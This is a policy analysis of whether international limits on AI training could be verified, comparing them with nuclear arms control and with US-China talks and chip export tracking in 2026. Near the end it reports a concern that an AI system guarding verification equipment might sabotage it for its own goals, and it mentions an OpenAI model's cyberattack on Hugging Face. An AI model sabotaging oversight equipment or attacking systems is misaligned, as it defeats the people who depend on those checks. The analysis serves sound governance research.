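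Baker asks whether checks on AI would be harder than checks that governments have already accepted. The review, which Baker wrote mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each of these areas, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, although some weaker earlier systems failed badly.

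Baker identifies three main difficulties for agreements on large-scale AI training and finds a nuclear precedent for each. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspections would cost money and disrupt business, but Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections. Governments have few laws or habits to build on, but nuclear inspections started with small, incomplete systems too.

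This "qualified optimism", as Baker calls it, depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to start a limited verification system that they could expand when political conditions allowed.

The argument addresses each difficulty separately, but an AI treaty would have to overcome all three. If governments had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each one, their chance of overcoming them all would be 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%. The first preparation is also nearly all of the technical problem. The claim that verification would be manageable once engineers had solved that problem is useful encouragement for governments, but it does not mean that existing tools are good enough.

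### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Any study of treaties starts from a biased sample, because failed deals rarely leave much of a record. Suppose rivals consider 100 agreements. They abandon 40 because they can't verify them and 30 because one side doesn't want limits, and the other 30 become treaties. A researcher who studies only the treaties will find that both political will and technology were usually sufficient. Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare helps correct this bias, but even they can study only rivalries that left evidence.

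The historical record also leaves out cheating that was never detected. Baker thinks few nuclear programmes have stayed secret, because states often want the prestige and deterrence that come from revealing a bomb. But a state that secretly trained a powerful AI model could use it without announcing it.

Physics also made nuclear monitoring easier. An underground explosion sends waves across borders even if the tester doesn't cooperate, so better instruments anywhere in the world can improve detection. A training run produces heat and uses electricity, but so does any other heavy use of the same chips. However, the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium, which gives AI verification one advantage.

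Private companies own most AI chips, but many nuclear power stations are also private, and their owners also worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. During negotiations over nuclear inspections, states with nuclear weapons volunteered their own civilian plants so that other countries' industries would not be at a disadvantage. The United States could make a similar offer by opening some of its own commercial data centres first. Baker also cites a 1998 report in which the IAEA said it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970, though the agency was assessing itself. AI companies may still have more to lose than nuclear plant owners, since someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

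The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Critics think the real amount is two to eight times smaller, but physics prevents it from falling much further. The computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. If it halved every year, it would fall about a millionfold in 20 years, the time between the founding of the Group of Scientific Experts and the 1996 treaty. If it halved every two years, it would still fall about a thousandfold. Daley therefore wants joint testing of AI verification to run in short cycles, with regular revisions.

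Rivals may also value a lead in AI more than a lead in warheads. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A lasting lead in AI would remove that basis. But the contrast is easy to exaggerate, because the Joint Chiefs wanted nuclear superiority in 1963 too. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, answered that the United States would face more risk without a test ban than with one. The same argument could persuade a country that led in AI but doubted its lead would last.

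### What tends to come first

The clearest breakthroughs followed political changes, such as new thinking in Moscow or the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. None of these cases shows an unwilling government being persuaded by a finished tool alone. Seismologists met Washington's 1963 standard almost 30 years before the complete test ban, and the Trilateral Initiative's equipment was never used.

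Early technical work still greatly affected what governments could do when the politics changed. The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to reach its first global monitoring test and nearly 19 to begin its third, but the final negotiations on the test-ban treaty lasted less than three years. If the seismologists had waited for a political mandate to ban tests, the treaty would probably have had a weaker monitoring system or started much later. Early engineering work also gave the INF Treaty's negotiators a head start.

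Preparation is most valuable where simple methods are not enough. Governments could send inspectors to count declared chips soon after agreeing to do so, much as they did with missiles. To verify workloads, they would need to begin joint research and testing years before they expected a treaty. Rivals could start with dummy workloads and old chips instead of their most valuable models, as seismologists started with earthquakes.

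Governments have also tended to start with limited verification and expand it later. IAEA inspectors at first checked only research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and began searching for secret ones only in the 1990s. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. An AI agreement could start with chips in the largest declared data centres and add workload checks as the tools improve.

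A small system can be hard to expand, however. The IAEA could adopt some new inspection technologies by majority vote, but wider access required each state's ratification, which took years longer and remains incomplete. An AI treaty would become outdated faster. If it allowed only the methods available when it was signed, as the Chip Security Act does for its first tracking rule, its members would have to renegotiate it whenever engineers developed a better method.

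## Whether the United States, China and other states would accept verification

Any effective treaty on AI chips would need both the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the last two meetings, their governments described some cooperation on AI risks. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other check its chips.

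### What the two governments have agreed

The September meeting produced a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

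On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next steps to be for the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nothing he described would slow AI development in either country. Six days later, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet operating.

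In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His position seemed to soften in Shenzhen, though his remarks there are hard to reconcile. He told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he afterwards told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

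These positions could be consistent, because two rivals can check each other without a global regulator, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. But Trump also told the summit that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and a limit on training runs would probably do that.

Bessent reported the most specific result, saying on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives China's more general account, in which Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human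 control. Neither government has reported any discussion of verification.

| Subject | What the governments have announced | What verification would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A direct channel | Records of what an AI system was told to do and which chips ran it |
| Testing of models | An exchange of methods | A chance to test the other side's models |
| Military decisions | An understanding that humans stay involved | Evidence from military command systems |
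| Size or pace of training | Nothing | Chip counts and workload checks |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI. Compute verification would not help much, because inspectors might establish how many chips an army has, and perhaps which model the chips ran, without learning whether an officer approved a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would still count as "involved" in the decision.

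The incident channel is more likely to create a demand for evidence. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, one government would assure the other that it was not launching a deliberate attack. A message through the channel would contain only the sender's assurance. If the chips involved had signed a record of the software they ran, the sender could offer that as evidence. A government might want that ability even if it rejected every limit on AI.

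### When a race rules out an agreement

Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race, and Trump said that whoever wins it "wins". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in America's lead, but considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, compares such statements with a formal model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake. Verification is most obviously useful in the third case. The column argues that winner-takes-all talk leaves the least room for agreement.

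In a simplified example, each state values both pausing at 4, both racing at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 3, a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause too, since 4 is more than 3. If racing alone is worth 10, the state will race whatever it expects its rival to do.

Good monitoring could still make the agreement work. In the second case, a state gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 2 if its rival detects the cheating and resumes the race. By the earlier formula, *G* / (*G* + *L*), the rival must have at least a 75% chance of detecting cheating to deter it. So a government that believes the winner takes all might accept an agreement, but only if it had a high chance of detecting cheating early enough to catch up. Today's tools can't provide that for hidden training runs.

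The column also reports that the trailing country in its model stops trying to overtake the leader when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. If that holds outside the model, sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with Beijing might improve the chances of an agreement more than tighter export controls would. Export controls could still buy time if China's leaders remained unconvinced of the danger.

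### China's objections

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI safety, but they and the state media attack restraints designed by the United States. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in an article quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The article fits what officials have said about American policy, though it is not a formal government position. The foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule on renting chips, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised "exclusive groupings" in AI.

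Amodei's proposal gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A Chinese official may see this as a request to accept second place permanently, even if an American may see it as a sensible precaution against a rival that keeps racing. Reliable verification would not settle that disagreement, which is about what the limits should be.

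China's internet regulator raised a more technical objection in July 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation. American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier. The regulator's claim could make Chinese buyers nervous even without proof, and it may also have suited a government that wanted them to choose domestic chips.

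Chinese companies seem to be turning away from the American chips they can legally buy. Bessent said in November that they had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already said that he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 even with American approval, and that it would not accept degraded chips (Pakistan Today, *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2025).

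Huang was worried about weaker performance, not tracking. Chinese commentators likewise blame American curbs in general for pushing companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States has restricted China's access to its best chips since 2022, which gave China a strong reason to develop alternatives with or without tracking. Fear of hidden functions was probably another reason, but there is little evidence that it was the main one.

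### How export tracking could undermine a treaty

Export tracking and treaty verification could use the same signed messages and timing servers, but the parties would have different roles. With export tracking, which is meant to keep chips out of China, the United States writes the rule, an American company supplies the software, and American officials act on the results. Under a treaty, China would check American chips and let its own be checked, and it would have to believe that the equipment did only what both sides had agreed. Chinese officials who have spent years treating location checks as an American surveillance tool may not accept them as neutral evidence.

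Tracking could also push Chinese buyers towards chips that the system doesn't cover. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and 700,000 of them are American models that can answer location checks. If it replaces 400,000 of those with domestic chips, a treaty that relied on the location checks would cover 30% of the country's chips instead of 70%. Inspectors who count chips in person could still count the domestic ones, but they would need access to Chinese factories to follow new chips from the start, whereas today they could learn a great deal from a few companies outside China.

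Smuggled chips create another difficulty. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, they make up about a third of China's AI computing power. To declare its full stock under a treaty, China would have to reveal them, which could expose the companies that hold them and the smuggling routes. China would be tempted to leave them undeclared. Negotiators could promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date, but many American lawmakers would see that as a reward for smuggling. China will also trust such a promise less if the United States hunts for these chips more aggressively.

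Export tracking could help a treaty by giving engineers large-scale experience with registers of chips and location checks, and by slowing the growth of the stock of smuggled chips. But only the United States would hold the resulting data. China would get no matching information about American chips unless a treaty provided it.

### Equipment that neither side controls

Much of the conflict disappears if the verification equipment is separate from the chip and both sides help build it. Network taps and power meters don't have to come from the company that made the chips, and engineers could adapt them to Chinese as well as American hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check, such as that certain chips are answering queries and not training a model. The chips' owner would keep its model weights, training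 data and customer data private.

Amodo develops verification hardware, so it has an interest in presenting the field as promising, but it describes practical work that goes beyond the proposals Baker and colleagues reviewed in early 2025. It is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200s and reruns some of the rack's computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These tests give a better indication of how the tools would handle cheating than a demonstration with a cooperative owner, though cheating by a state would be much harder to detect than cheating on a research cluster.

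Separate devices could hide a transmitter just as a chip could. As a precaution, the inspected state can pick some devices at random from a large batch and take them apart. Opening 60 devices gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad device if its rival has tampered with 5% of the batch, but only a 6% chance if the rival has tampered with one device in 1,000. The inspected state can reduce the remaining risk by deciding at random where each unopened device goes, so that the rival can't choose to send a tampered device to a sensitive site.

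This works best for simple devices that engineers can examine completely, unlike a leading-edge AI chip.

Verification equipment developed jointly by the United States and China would be a good way to address the fear that American tracking software is a spying tool. It would not remove the reason to hide smuggled chips, and it could not monitor undeclared data centres. It also isn't ready, so a government that wants location checks on exported chips now will have to use Nvidia's software or something similar. The United States could limit the suspicion this causes by keeping remote shutdown out of the export system, publishing the code, and working with Chinese engineers on separate equipment for a treaty.

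### What host states gain and lose

Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states have data centres that American companies want to supply and Chinese companies want to rent. Their cooperation matters for export rules because officials can't easily inspect a foreign building without the local government's consent. It would also matter for a treaty, because a company could otherwise rent enough chips for a forbidden training run in a country that had not joined.

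Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates promised the United States some help on 15 November, when they joined Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia did not sign. According to VOA, the signatories say they will work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technology. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) adds that the declaration stresses cooperation in enforcing each other's rules.

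The declaration is a general promise that a country could honour without putting location software on any chips. Singapore has gone further. Its officers accompanied American agents to Megaspeed, and its prosecutors have charged people over false statements to server suppliers. In both cases it acted under its own laws, which may be easier for a government to accept than a foreign system that reports directly to Washington.

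Host states mainly stand to gain chips from verification. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the November rule also increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. A government that can show where its existing chips are has a better case for importing more. Checks might also protect honest data centres from suspicion when a neighbour is found to be smuggling chips.

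Their likely objections are partly about money. A data centre that has to check who owns its customers may lose Chinese business, and one that reports to an American company may worry other clients. A host government may also dislike being asked to police a rivalry between two of its trading partners, especially when no one inspects the data centres in either rival's territory.

The United States may also offer less in return than host states hope. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, a Gulf state could accept every check and still lose the investment it wanted. China is offering alternatives. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Its chips may be worse, but a host that can't rely on American supplies has less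 reason to accept American conditions.

A treaty might be easier for some hosts to accept than export tracking, because inspectors would apply the same rules to Chinese and American customers and the host would not have to choose a side. But the host would have to admit foreign inspectors, and a government with its own military or intelligence work in the inspected buildings would face the same trade-off between transparency and security as the great powers.

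### What the calls for pacing reveal

Some of the strongest pressure for an agreement comes from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of automated AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one now.

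Frontier AI developers who urge international coordination point to both political and technical obstacles. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning as being that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that tools to coordinate do not yet exist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all might be better off if they slowed together.

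The letter is fairly good evidence that the technology is incomplete, because many of the signatories would have to work under any system of checks and know what their companies could hide. It is weaker evidence that they are willing to slow down. The Decoder notes that they disagree with one another, and people who want a pause as soon as possible and people who hope never to use one can both support a request for tools. Funding verification research would also be a very small sacrifice for a government compared with giving up a lead in AI, so a government that refused to fund it could hardly blame the state of the technology.

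In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the request became a call to slow down. Amodei wrote that companies must reduce the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, partly because AI was starting to help build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
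2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending with a full pause.

The first step needs access more than new technology. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. This supports MIRI's argument that people can do the work of unfinished tools when the inspected party is willing. But a company that has invited evaluators has less reason to deceive them than a state under suspicion, and evaluators inside American companies would learn nothing about Chinese ones.

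The more ambitious an agreement with China, the more it would depend on technology. For one of his later stages, Amodei proposes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, modeled on the SALT missile agreements. The New Indian Express column objects that this limit requires "a speedometer nobody has built", because nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. Amodei concedes that companies or states might find ways around limits on the inputs to AI development.

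Trump's first response, within three days, was to call fear of AI a "hoax", according to the column, and Global Times attacked the proposal's motives. Both rejected the aim. Neither said that a slowdown would be acceptable once inspectors could verify it, which would have been evidence that the tools were the main obstacle. Public statements don't always give a government's real reasons, but these suggest that better tools would not have changed the answer in September.

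By late November Trump was talking about joint guardrails, although no verification tool had improved much in those two months. The change came from politics, though it is small and could easily reverse. If the two governments now try to turn that talk into a limit on AI training, they will need the tools requested in the July letter.

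## How long each constraint would take to remove

An obstacle that takes years to remove needs attention early, even if it looks smaller than the others. For exported chips, the political obstacle has been slower to remove than the technical one. Nvidia confirmed that it had location software seven months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, but the Act had not become law after 19 months. Once it did, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to write the first rule. For a treaty between rival governments, the technical work alone would take years, and nobody knows when they might agree.

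### Published estimates

The most detailed estimates are Scher and Thiergart's from November 2024, which cover the time needed to design and deploy each tool.

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their owners | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates and perimeters | Less than 2 years |
| Sensors that record chips' power use or network traffic | 1–3 years |
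| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Delay-based location checks | 2–4 years |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including the time for them to make up most of the stock |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust to do the rerunning | 1–6 years |

Engineers could develop several of these tools at once, so the total time depends on whichever necessary tool takes longest. Inspectors could start counting chips much sooner, and MIRI thinks they could start almost immediately if governments let them in.

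Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" because they include strong political will. They produced the figures quickly and have low confidence in most of them. The table therefore shows how long the engineering might take once the political obstacles are gone, and a few researchers on short grants would need longer.

Nvidia's location software became generally available 18 months after Scher and Thiergart predicted that location checks would take two to four years. This only partly tests their estimate, because they were planning for a state that might extract a chip's key, and Nvidia has not shown that its software would withstand such an attack. The IAPS estimate of about a year was for tracking exports, which is easier.

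Harack and colleagues assessed which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify "presuming five years of serious effort". The five years start only when that effort does, so the figure is not a forecast of when verification will be ready. Over that period, the rating for rules on what data centres compute went from "no" to "yes", and the rating for a system to detect AI emergencies went from "no" to "maybe". Rules on AI-enabled weapons improved only from "very limited" to "limited". The "yes" for data centres is more reassuring because the assessment made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about cheating. Elsewhere, they say a few years of intense work might be enough for data centres.

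The time needed to set up an inspection body has to be judged from precedents rather than estimates. In its notes, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) dates the IAEA's statute to 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1970, and START I to 1991, after nine years of negotiation. Even a domestic system takes time. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a bill in 2026 to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Those verifiers will not inspect chips, and California does not need a rival's consent to appoint them.

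Inspectors also need their own money. When the research group METR investigated a cyberattack by an OpenAI model on the AI company Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI paid for, according to Stan. Rival governments would probably not accept an inspector funded by the party being inspected.

### Two schedules

Let *A* be the number of years until governments reach an agreement, *R* the years of research the tools still need, and *D* the years needed to manufacture and install them. If research starts only after the agreement, working verification arrives after

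*A* + *R* + *D*

years. If research starts now and runs alongside the politics, it arrives after

max(*A*, *R*) + *D*

years. The difference between the two is whichever of *A* and *R* is smaller.

In the table, *R* is five years, as Harack and colleagues assumed. *D* is one year, the time Scher and Thiergart allow for mass-producing secure processors and fitting them to existing chips.

| Years until agreement | Research starts after the agreement | Research starts now | Years saved |
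|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Never | Never | Never | 0 |

Research that starts now saves the most time if an agreement is at least five years away. If a crisis produces an agreement within six months, only research from earlier years will help much. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Tim Fist works, expects that in that case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work of certifying that a rival was complying.

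Nobody can predict such a crisis, so there is a case for early research even if no agreement is in sight. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that their preferred way of pacing AI would be "impossible to implement" without preparation now. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but think the preparation is cheap enough to be worthwhile anyway.

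Some of the engineering work done before an agreement would be wasted. If no agreement comes, the equipment may sit unused, as the plutonium detectors of the Trilateral Initiative did. Engineers could also perfect a tool for verifying a rule that the agreement doesn't include. Amodo notes that some of its tools can verify several different rules while others work for only one, and it has asked companies and governments which rules they care about most. Without an answer, engineers would do better to start with parts that many agreements would need, such as network taps and tamper-proof cases.

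Delaying research would also make violations easier to hide, because they would require fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about three each year. Suppose governments reach an agreement in five years, when a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips. If research on verification tools started now, the tools would be ready a year after the agreement, when the same run would need about 3,300 chips. If research started only when the agreement was signed, the tools would be ready six years after the agreement, when the run would need about 14 chips.

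The past rate may not continue, and an agreement could slow it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban some AI research as well as large training runs, so inspectors would have to verify both bans.

### Chips that are already installed

Building a verification mechanism into new chips does nothing for the chips people already own. Suppose the number of chips grows by a factor *g* each year, every new chip has the mechanism, and nobody retires an old one. If there are *N* chips at the start, there are *N* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years, and *N* of them are old. The share with the mechanism is therefore

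1 − *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

Two published counts give a rough value for *g*. Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in November 2024, and Epoch AI's more recent count is 20.2 million. If the first count was 4 million and the second came two years later, the stock grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of chip, so the table also shows slower and faster growth.

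| Years after every new chip has the mechanism | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2.2 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 79% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |

If every new chip had the mechanism from tomorrow, 98% of the stock would have it after five years, but the number of chips without it would still be 20.2 million. A state would need only 0.05% of those to assemble a hidden cluster of 10,000. At the same growth rate, starting a year later would leave about 44 million chips without the mechanism instead of 20 million.

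This matters much less for export tracking than for a treaty, because most buyers want new chips, but a state could use old ones to cheat on a treaty.

Old chips won't necessarily wear out in time to solve the problem. Each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per unit of electricity as the previous year's, so a five-year-old chip uses roughly ten times as much electricity as a new one for the same job. A cloud company would probably replace the old chip, but a government with a secret project might keep using it and pay for the electricity. Better algorithms also let that government do more with the same chips every year.

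Location software can run on some existing chips, but stronger checks require someone to visit the chips. Technicians could add a secure processor and tamper-proof case to each chip, or inspectors could monitor unaltered chips with cameras and sensors. A firmware update could instead make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one to three years but would be very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it.

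All the physical methods require inspectors to find the chips first. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking resales now, and suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres. Governments could take both steps long before the more advanced tools were ready, which would leave fewer old chips to search for later.

### Is unreadiness just a lack of will?

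Someone who blames politics can reasonably reply to these timetables that the tools are unfinished because governments chose not to pay for them. Known grants and announcements totaled only about $14 million at most across 2024 and 2025. In 2026, IFP found that most of the promising technologies had still not become working prototypes, and it thought they were too far from making money for industry to finish them alone.

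IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to pay for the underlying science. The NSF has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme of new research organisations. Verification projects could apply, but the programme reserves no money for them. IFP thinks philanthropists may well fill the gap, in which case it would rather the NSF spent its limited money elsewhere.

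More ambitious projects look affordable too. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a full-scale one. These estimates are for a facility to protect American AI models from theft, and one that a rival also had to trust would probably cost more. Even so, RAND's estimate for the small version is about a tenth of the budget requested for BIS for one year.

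The United States once funded verification research before it needed the tools. It greatly increased seismology funding around 1960, and the research programme that followed, Project Vela, later helped it check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. Nobody has increased spending on AI verification on anything like that scale, so some of the delay is a political choice.

Paying for research takes a different kind of will from accepting inspections. A government can spend $50 million on prototypes without letting a foreign inspector into any of its buildings, and that spending would still shorten the wait for verification if the government later agreed to inspections. Calling both decisions "political will" hides that funding research is easier.

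Money also can't guarantee that a solution exists. IFP gives the example of an agreement that allows a certain kind of training only to make a model safer, which "may be impossible to verify in principle". If every unsolved problem counted as a lack of funding, no obstacle could count as technical, so the test is whether well-funded engineers succeed.

Prizes would probably help with some problems. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a particular model produced an output without revealing anything else, but they currently take far too much extra computing. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, paid out over $4 million for faster proofs. Its entrants achieved average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category. Prizes work well for problems like this because anyone can measure the speed-up.

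Resistance to cheating is harder to measure, so IFP proposes a more elaborate contest. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips, a research budget and a mock agreement with the other teams. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. IFP accepts that the contest could not reproduce what a major intelligence service would do to defeat a real treaty.

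### What faster engineering would buy

Better engineering tools, including AI systems that write software and design hardware, could shorten the research. If the research runs alongside the political negotiations, this helps only until the research takes less time than reaching an agreement.

Suppose the five years of research consist of three years of engineering and two years of testing by the rival. This split is invented, but some period of testing is unavoidable, because neither side would trust equipment that only the other had examined. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the research falls from 5 years to 2.3. With an agreement three years away and a year for installation, verification would arrive after four years instead of six. Making the engineering a hundred times faster would not shorten this further, because installation would still have to wait for the agreement.

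If the agreement already existed, the same improvement would cut the wait from 6 years to 3.3, and most of the remaining time would go to testing and installation. AI could help with the testing, but each government would want to use an AI system it trusted. Technicians would still have to make the devices and fit them to millions of chips.

AI would also make verification harder. If it doubled the speed of both algorithm and verification research, the tools would be ready in 2.5 years instead of 5, but the computing needed for a dangerous model would shrink ninefold a year instead of threefold. By the time the tools were ready, the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of 243, the same as without the speedup. It would then shrink ninefold instead of threefold during the year of installation, so verifiers would end up worse off unless verification research sped up more than AI research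 did.

Attackers would get faster too. Scher and Thiergart use a definition in which today's most capable operations involve about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They suggest that a future operation might use 100,000 AI systems that match or exceed human experts. Programmers can update software in response, but a flaw in a chip or a tamper-proof case may last until someone replaces the part. Scher and Thiergart also worry that an AI system protecting the verification equipment might sabotage it if that served the system's own goals. They think it is probably futile to design defences now against AI far more capable than people.

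A verification mechanism for a treaty therefore needs to be easy to update or cheap to replace. But an update could add a way to cheat, so each side must be able to check the other's updates.

### Observations that would settle more of the dispute

Some of the evidence that would separate the two explanations could arrive within a few years.

| What might happen | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
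| Commerce requires location checks, and smugglers routinely fake the replies | The technology was the obstacle, even for exports |
| Commerce requires location checks, and honest customers fail so often that officials ignore the alerts | The technology worked in demonstrations but was not ready for wide use |
| The checks survive independent attacks at low cost, but Commerce accepts scheduled audits instead | Political will was the obstacle |
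| Governments fund workload verification generously for five years, and testers still defeat every prototype | The problem was harder than a shortage of money |
| A jointly tested tool meets the detection and secrecy standards both governments set beforehand, and they still refuse to use it | Neither government wanted the limit |
| A government drops its objections after a less revealing tool passes its tests | Its unwillingness depended on the technology |

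No single result would settle every case. If a smuggler defeated Nvidia's software, that would be weak evidence about inspectors counting chips in person, and a government might refuse a good tool because of an unrelated quarrel. The fifth observation would be the most persuasive for a treaty, but it requires two rival governments to state their standards in advance, and a government that expected to refuse anyway would have little reason to do that.

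The earliest evidence is likely to come from tests that need no agreement, such as the government-funded attacks on Lucid Computing's testbed. If the attackers keep breaking the tools after repeated repairs, advocates of an early treaty should expect a longer wait. If the attackers can no longer break them, the next step would be a test by a more capable attacker, and only a government can supply one comparable to a rival's intelligence service.
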